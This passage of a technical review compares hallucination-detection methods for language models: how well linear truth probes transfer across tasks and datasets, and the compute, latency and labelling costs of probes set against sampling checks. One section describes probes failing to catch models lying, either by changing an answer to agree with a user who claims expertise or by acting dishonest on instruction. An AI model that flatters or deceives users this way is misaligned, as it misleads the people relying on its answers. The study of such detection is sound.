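Changing the task can hurt a probe's performance much more than changing the model that generated the text. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven question sets, which cover general facts (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). A language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

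Probes trained on one of the three general-fact sets worked on the other two, but probes generally did much worse on other kinds of question. The researchers compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes, which each worked well on the other's questions, scored above 0.7.

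"Orthogonal" in the title is too strong a word for cosines of up to 0.5. The hidden states in the main experiment had 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02, so even 0.3 would be far more similarity than expected by chance.

The failed attempts to improve transfer are more convincing evidence. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, its performance dropped substantially. They then combined the six individual probes, using labelled answers from the seventh set to find the best weight for each. The combination still performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh set alone, so the other six directions didn't contain everything needed for the new task.

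In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues found even weaker transfer. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions from supplied passages, summarise articles or turn structured data into prose. As in CH-Wang and colleagues' tasks, a hallucination is anything in the output that the source doesn't support.

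Logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.795 on RAGTruth as a whole, but only 0.64 to 0.69 on each task separately. The overall score was higher because the tasks had different error rates. About 86% of Llama's data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Flagging every data-to-text response and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.712, without checking any response for errors. A probe could easily learn this rule, because the hidden states identified the data-to-text task perfectly.

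When the researchers applied the probe to SQuAD, its AUROC fell to 0.514. Four other kinds of detector scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The next table shows the results when they moved a logistic regression probe between the RAGTruth tasks.

| Training task | Tested on questions | Tested on data-to-text | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.572 | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Data-to-text | 0.560 | 0.556 | 0.446 |
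| Summaries | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.601 |

The probes averaged 0.515 on a new task, which is close to chance. But they averaged only 0.576 on the task they were trained for, so their scores couldn't drop much before reaching chance. The table is better evidence that these probes were weak than that a good probe can't transfer.

### Do different kinds of truth share a direction?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have both general and task-specific truth directions. They tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of short statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

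The same probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the user's expectations and counted as a lie. Training on the second kind and testing on ordinary statements gave an AUROC of 0.28, worse than guessing. The reversed labels probably explain much of this, because the probe learned from them to classify true statements as lies.

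A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind often fails to find it. This conflicts less with Azizian and colleagues' results than it seems to. Their probe trained on all seven question sets also came close to the task-specific probes, and leaving out the target task caused the large losses. Ying and colleagues agree that reliably detecting the first kind of lying requires examples of it.

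Success after joint training doesn't prove that the tasks share a truth direction, either. Suppose two tasks have truth directions at right angles, and each direction separates true from false on its own task with d = 3, an AUROC of 0.98, but not at all on the other task. If the noise along the two directions is independent and equally large, a probe that adds them keeps the full signal on each task but has √2 times the noise. Its d falls to 2.1 and its AUROC to 0.93 on both tasks, although the model has no common truth direction.

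Azizian and colleagues found that adding their seven probes' weights worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, as would be expected if the joint probe combined separate directions. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction could be a combination of specific ones. In a steering test on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction reduced it. The good transfer between the five kinds of statement is therefore stronger evidence of a shared direction than the joint probe is.

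Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to compare probes, because it treats every entry of the hidden state as equally important. They use a version that takes the data's covariance matrix Σ into account:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights. For example, a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6, so they appear to disagree. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 25, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the new measure gives (25 − 4) / (25 + 4) = 0.72. This is higher because the first entry varies much more and so largely determines both probes' scores.

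This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The 98% is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probes trained on each test set were nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores correlated strongly with theirs had to do well too. The measure describes transfer better than cosine similarity does, but it can't predict performance on a new task, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that task.

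### Readers with a source document

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) got much better results on RAGTruth by running the source, the question and the finished response through a separate reader model. They average the reader's hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer, reduce the average to 512 numbers and apply logistic regression. They trained the probes on 15,090 responses from six generators.

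AUROC on the test set was 0.879 with a 3B reader and 0.894 with a 14B one. Some of this performance comes from the same effect that Dubanowska and colleagues identified, because error rates varied between generators, from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each generator separately, the 14B reader averaged 0.857. Removing a generator from the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. They didn't test probes on the generators' own hidden states, so the experiment can't show whether a separate reader performs worse than those probes would.

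How well the probes transferred to another dataset, HaluEval, depended on the task. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The probes were trained on RAGTruth summaries, so having the same type of task in the training data wasn't enough for good transfer.

Even so, these results are far above Dubanowska and colleagues' near-chance scores. Overfitting may explain part of the gap. Without the reduction to 512 numbers, and with the default penalty on large weights, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored as high as 0.9995 on their training data but only 0.79 to 0.85 on the test set. A stronger penalty fixed this as well as the reduction did. Probes that memorise their training examples are unlikely to work on other data, but nobody has tested whether the improved method would have prevented the failure on SQuAD.

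### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from what each study counts as a hallucination. In RAGTruth, the evidence is in the prompt, so the reader can compare the response with the source and needs little knowledge. This may be why the 3B reader did almost as well as the 14B one. A claim about Vovin's fellowship comes with no source, so the reader must already have learned something relevant. On GPT-4o mini's biographies, the 405B reader scored 0.083 higher than the 3B reader. The RAGTruth results support using a separate reader to check a response against a document, but they aren't evidence that the same probe could check facts about the world.

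Answer format matters too. Han and colleagues' probes transferred between Llama models, but GPT-4o mini had rewritten all of the claims in a similar style. Obeso and colleagues' generators all answered the same prompts. In both cases, the probes were tested on familiar kinds of text even when the generator was new. Azizian and colleagues' probes had to transfer from naming a person to solving an arithmetic problem. Probes don't always fail on a new format. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes also did well on mathematics solutions, though solution length may have helped, and they had been trained on much more varied text than a single question set.

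Labels can differ even when the tasks look alike. Azizian and colleagues label a whole answer by whether it matches a reference, Han and colleagues label each claim by whether a source supports it, and Ying and colleagues sometimes label a true statement as a lie. Rathmayr and colleagues trained one set of probes on RAGTruth's human labels and another on question-answering data, with labels based on word overlap with the reference answer and no source document in the input. On RAGTruth, the question-answering probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72, despite having at least six times as many training examples. The two sets also differed in other settings, but with the largest of these differences removed, the RAGTruth-trained probes still scored 0.08 to 0.21 higher.

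## What each method costs to run and to set up

A probe runs on existing text, while a sampling method has to generate more. Han and colleagues claim that their probes therefore use up to 100 times fewer FLOPs (floating-point operations, mostly multiplications and additions inside the model) than a sampling method of similar accuracy. The actual factor can range from 2 to several hundred, depending on how many samples the sampling method draws and which model compares them.

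One rule is enough for a rough count. When a model processes a token, each of its parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so for a model with N parameters

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens

The rule applies to both input and output tokens. It assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number used per token. The rule ignores the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, which is small for answers of a few hundred tokens.

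### Counting the operations for one answer

Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a biography of 512 tokens, the maximum in Han and colleagues' experiments. The model's 30 test biographies contained 2,138 claims, or about 71 each. Assume that each claim has 20 tokens, and that SelfCheckGPT's sampling method, applied to claims, compares each one with 20 extra answers of 512 tokens. Each comparison then takes about 550 tokens, for the extra answer, the claim and a short instruction.

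| Step | Tokens | Model | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | 512 | 405B | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Read the claims for the probe | 1,420 | 405B | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Read the claims for the probe | 1,420 | 8B | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Write 20 more answers | 10,240 | 405B | 8.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Compare 71 claims with 20 samples | 781,000 | 405B | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Compare 71 claims with 20 samples | 781,000 | 0.4B | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |

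The claim probe takes more computation than its description suggests. Each rewritten claim repeats the subject's name, which makes the claims together almost three times as long as the answer, so reading them takes almost three times as many operations as writing the answer did. The probe's 71 weighted sums add only about 2.3 million operations.

The compute needed for the sampling method depends almost entirely on which model compares the claims with the samples. If the 405B model does it, the 1,420 comparisons take 76 times as much compute as writing the samples. A small natural language inference model, such as the DeBERTa-large model that Bouchard and colleagues used, has about 0.4 billion parameters and needs almost no compute for the comparisons. An option between these two is to put the sample before the claim in the prompt, so that the 405B model can process each sample once, store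 the result and reuse it for all 71 claims.

The next table gives the cost of sampling and checking as a multiple of the claim probe's cost, with the 405B model as the reader.

| Checker | 20 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 405B model, rereading the sample for every claim | 560 | 140 |
| 405B model, reading each sample once | 52 | 13 |
| 0.4B entailment model | 7.8 | 1.9 |

The bottom right cell gives the fairest comparison, because Bouchard and colleagues recommend entailment checks as the default and found almost no gain beyond five samples. In that comparison, the claim probe saves only about half the computation.

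The probe needs much less compute when a smaller model reads the claims. Han and colleagues' 8B reader judged the 405B model's claims about as well as the 405B model did, with a fiftieth of the operations. Five samples and an entailment model then take about 98 times as much compute as the probe. A hundredfold saving is therefore possible even against an efficient sampling method, but most of it comes from the smaller reader. Sampling can't be moved to a smaller model in the same way, because it has to measure how much the generator's own answers vary.

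More elaborate sampling methods need more comparisons. Bouchard and colleagues' answers had about 25 claims each, so checking one answer against ten samples took about 250 comparisons. The graph-based methods also split the samples into claims, which roughly tripled the number of distinct claims and raised the total to about 750 comparisons. These methods need a language model to split and merge the claims. Matching each claim with the most similar claim in every sample would have taken about 6,250 comparisons, and Bouchard and colleagues left that method out because it required too much computation.

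The semantic isotropy score of Bhardwaj and colleagues replaces the comparisons with one embedding per sample. In the 20-sample example, an embedding model of 0.4 billion parameters would cut the compute for checking from 6.2 × 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10¹² FLOPs. Total compute would fall by only 7%, because the 405B model would still have to write 20 answers.

The comparison would favour the probe more for models that reason at length before answering. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each 512-token answer, each sample takes about 20 times as much compute, while the claims stay the same length. Even five samples with a small checker would then take 37 times as much compute as the claim probe on the 405B model.

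### Where the factor of 100 comes from

Han and colleagues' claim of a 100-fold difference refers only to a comparison between their probe and the closeness method of Jiang and colleagues, with ten samples on Llama 3.1 405B. It doesn't cover SelfCheckGPT, because their version of that method draws no extra samples. With five samples, they put the compute for the sampling methods at more than ten times the probe's. They also give the main figure inconsistently, as "up to" 100 times in the abstract and "over" 100 times in the list of contributions.

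By the rule of 2N, a multi-sample check would need a checker with about 43 billion parameters to take 100 times as much compute as the claim probe. This assumes that the samples contain three times as many distinct claims as one answer, as in Bouchard and colleagues' data, so the program compares about 213 claims with 11 answers. Writing the ten extra answers takes 3.6 times the probe's compute. With the comparisons included, the total would be about 900 times the probe's compute if the 405B model were the checker, and 4.5 times with a 0.4B model. GPT-4o mini did these comparisons in Han and colleagues' experiment, and OpenAI hasn't published its size.

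The factor may instead come from a simpler formula. Han and colleagues write that the computation required by graph-based methods grows with k(k + 1), where k is the number of samples. This gives 110 for ten samples and 30 for five, which fits both of their claims. But only the comparisons can grow that fast, because each new sample may add claims and every claim has to be compared with every answer. The computation needed to generate the samples grows in proportion to k. The formula is also a worst case, since later samples mostly repeat earlier claims.

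Every method in the comparison also needs claim splitting, so including it would add the same amount of compute to each and lower the ratio. Han and colleagues say the probe takes a single forward pass per claim, which suggests that they left splitting out. Leaving it out makes little difference with a 405B reader, but with an 8B reader, splitting could easily take more compute than the probe, because the splitter has to write all 1,420 tokens that the reader then reads.

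The absolute numbers in the paper are harder to explain. The compute axis for the 405B model runs from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so its lowest mark is 64 times the estimate above of 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for the probe, which includes generating the answer. The axes for the 70B and 8B models start at about 40 times the corresponding estimates. If each axis showed the total for all 30 biographies, the estimates for all three models would be within a factor of about two of the lowest mark. But Han and colleagues say they multiplied the figure's values by the number of people to get the total for the whole project, which implies that each value is for one biography. The paper doesn't give the full calculation, so the gap remains unexplained. An error that affected every method by the same factor wouldn't change the ratio between them.

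### Token probes and semantic entropy for each entity

A token probe doesn't require running the text through the model a second time. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 entries in each hidden state, so the probe's weighted sum takes about 33,000 operations per token. The model uses 810 billion operations per token, about 25 million times as many. The largest model on which Obeso and colleagues trained a token probe has 70 billion parameters and hidden states half as long, so its probe takes half as many operations.

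A probe avoids an extra pass only when it reads the model that is writing. As Obeso and colleagues point out, checking another model's text requires an extra pass through a reader model. For a 512-token answer and an 8B reader, that pass takes 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, about a third of what the same reader needs for the rewritten claims. A LoRA probe can also run as a separate pass over the finished answer. This would keep its adapters from changing what the model writes, but it would take as much compute as reading the answer again.

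The semantic entropy method in the same study needs far more computation. It generates ten continuations for each entity, which form 45 pairs. GPT-4.1 judges whether each continuation in a pair entails the other, so each entity needs up to 90 judgements. Prasad and colleagues counted 64 entities per answer for Gemma 3 12B. At that rate, one answer needs 640 continuations and up to 5,760 judgements.

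At ten tokens each, twice the typical length of an entity, the continuations add up to 6,400 tokens, about three times the longest answer Obeso and colleagues allowed. GPT-4.1 would have to read another 576,000 tokens to judge them, at 100 tokens per judgement. A program could skip many of these judgements. For example, if all ten continuations for an entity mean the same thing, comparing nine pairs is enough to group them. Even so, this design multiplies the work by the number of entities, whereas SelfCheckGPT uses the same set of samples for all the claims in an answer.

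### Computation and delay

A method that uses fewer operations isn't always faster. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware loads all the model's weights from memory. The 405B model's weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. When the model reads existing text, it can process all the tokens together and load the weights far fewer times. Reading 1,420 tokens of claims is therefore much quicker than writing 1,420 tokens, although the 2N rule gives the same number of operations for both.

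The model can also generate the samples in parallel. All 20 start from the same prompt, which the model processes only once, and each time the hardware loads the weights, it can compute the next token of every sample. In *Consistency Is the Key*, going from five samples to 20 raised the run time of SelfCheckGPT's prompting method by only 68%. If the program starts the samples together with the main answer, they may be ready when the answer is. On a busy service, though, the extra samples take capacity from other users' requests, so the service produces fewer answers per hour.

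With a claim probe, splitting the answer into claims probably causes the longest wait. The auxiliary model has to write about 1,420 tokens of claims, which takes 14 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Writing the answer takes five seconds at the same speed. Splitting each paragraph as soon as it's finished would shorten the wait. Sampling methods that score claims have the same delay, so with enough hardware they might return their scores only a little later than a claim probe. Only the token probe can flag an error while the model is still writing the sentence.

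Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, measured how long the probe itself takes to run. They had Llama 2 7B answer 50 questions about supplied passages and scored the answers with five kinds of probe. Generating an answer took 4.33 seconds on average, and scoring it took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, or 0.03% to 0.15% of that time. The probes were all small nonlinear neural networks, some of them transformers, that read up to 96 tokens at all 32 layers, so a linear probe on one hidden state should be faster still.

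Those percentages probably understate the relative delay, because 4.33 seconds is slow for short answers from a 7B model. If a faster system wrote the answers in a tenth of the time, the slowest probe would still add only about 1.5%. The test doesn't cover long answers or the time needed to split them into claims.

### Labels, weights and new models

A probe has set-up costs that sampling methods mostly don't have. Han and colleagues measured a labelling cost of about $6.60 per 1,000 LongFact claims, with a third going to the language model and two thirds to web searches. At that rate, labelling the 4,469 training claims for their 405B probe costs about $30, and labelling the claims for all five of their models costs about $100.

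Obeso and colleagues call their labelling expensive but don't give a price. The five models in their study supplied about 22,000 long training answers. If each answer contained 64 entities and labelling an entity cost as much as labelling a claim, the total would be about $9,300. The smaller sets of 2,000 answers, which gave probes only slightly lower AUROCs, would cost about $850 each. Obeso and colleagues have published their labelled answers, so other groups can avoid part of this expense.

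Access to the model can be a bigger obstacle than the price of labels. Sampling works through any interface that returns text, but a probe's user has to run the reader on hardware they control. At two bytes per parameter, the 405B model doesn't fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, while an 8B reader takes 16 gigabytes and fits on one chip. A company that buys its answers from a closed model can therefore use a probe with a small reader, though the probe may be less accurate on text from an unfamiliar model family.

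Each new reader model also needs a new probe, because the entries of its hidden state have no fixed relation to those of another model's, and the two vectors may differ in length. The builder can reuse the labels, since whether a claim is true doesn't depend on which model reads it. Running 4,469 claims of 20 tokens through a new 405B model takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, as much as writing about 170 answers. New labels are worth buying when the new model makes different kinds of error, or when users start asking about other subjects.

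When there is no budget for truth labels, a builder can use the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues, which are trained using sampled answers instead. The builder generates ten extra answers per training question once, rather than for every question users ask.

### When the labels pay for themselves

The number of answers needed to recover the set-up cost is

set-up cost / (cost of sampling one answer − cost of probing one answer)

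Han and colleagues report that about 440 hours on A100 chips amounted to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ per hour. If an hour on one chip costs $2, a dollar buys about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The table uses this rate to convert FLOPs to dollars for the example answer from the 405B model, and assumes that labels cost $29.50. It leaves out claim splitting because both methods need it.

| Sampling method replaced | Reader for the probe | Saving per answer | Answers needed |
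|---|---|---|---|
| 5 samples, 0.4B checker | 405B | $0.005 | 6,200 |
| 5 samples, 0.4B checker | 8B | $0.010 | 3,000 |
| 20 samples, 0.4B checker | 405B | $0.034 | 860 |
| 20 samples, 405B checker rereading each sample | 405B | $2.80 | 11 |

A public chatbot would quickly produce more answers than any of these numbers, but a researcher who wants to check 200 biographies would do better with samples and an entailment model. The first three rows probably overstate the number of answers needed, because hardware runs well below full speed when it generates text, so each operation takes longer when generating samples than when reading text.

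Labor costs affect the break-even point more than chip prices do. If setting up the pipeline and checking a sample of labels takes an engineer one day, at $500, the break-even point in the first row rises from 6,200 answers to about 110,000. A token probe trained on $9,300 of labels would need about 950,000 answers to break even with five-sample checking, though it would also save the cost of splitting claims.

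A third option is to look the claims up on the web, which costs about $0.47 per answer for all 71 claims at Han and colleagues' price. Five samples with a small checker cost about $0.01, but 20 samples with the 405B model rereading each one for every claim cost about $2.80, six times as much as the search. The search would also give better evidence than the 20-sample check, because it can catch errors that the model repeats in every sample.

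### Using the probe first

A cheaper system could run the probe on everything and draw samples only where the probe is unsure. If the program samples a share q of the answers, the average cost per answer is

cost of the probe + q × cost of sampling

With the 405B model as the reader, the claim probe takes 52% as much compute as five samples with a small checker. A program that runs the probe first would therefore have to skip sampling for more than half of all answers to save any compute. With an 8B reader, the probe takes about 1% as much compute as the sampling, so skipping a few answers in a hundred is enough. A token probe on the generator takes almost no compute, which makes it the most natural first stage.

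Checking only doubtful claims saves much less compute than checking only doubtful answers. Each sample is a whole biography, so the program has to draw all the samples if even one claim needs checking. If the probe flags 1% of claims as doubtful, independently of one another, an answer with 71 claims has a 51% chance of containing at least one flagged claim. If it flags 20%, practically every answer contains one. At that rate, checking only the flagged claims would still cut the number of comparisons by 80%, but with a small checker the comparisons take only 7% as much compute as the sampling.

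The program could instead generate short continuations for each doubtful passage, as Obeso and colleagues did. Ten continuations of ten tokens for each of 14 doubtful entities come to 1,400 tokens, a little over half of what five full samples require. However, their results with this form of semantic entropy were weak. Asking questions about each doubtful claim would also take little compute, but it worked badly on atomic claims in Bouchard and colleagues' tests.

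Searches don't share a fixed cost, so sending only the doubtful claims to a search engine lowers the cost in proportion to the number of claims checked. Checking the 14 lowest-scoring claims out of 71 would cost about $0.09 per answer, compared with $0.47 for checking all of them.

Any such filter gives up some accuracy, because a false claim that the probe confidently passes never reaches the second stage, even if the samples would have disagreed about it. Running both methods on every answer avoids this loss, and the combination generally did best in Phillips and colleagues' tests on short questions. To measure the loss, the builder could run both methods on a few hundred labelled answers and count the false claims that the probe passes but sampling catches.
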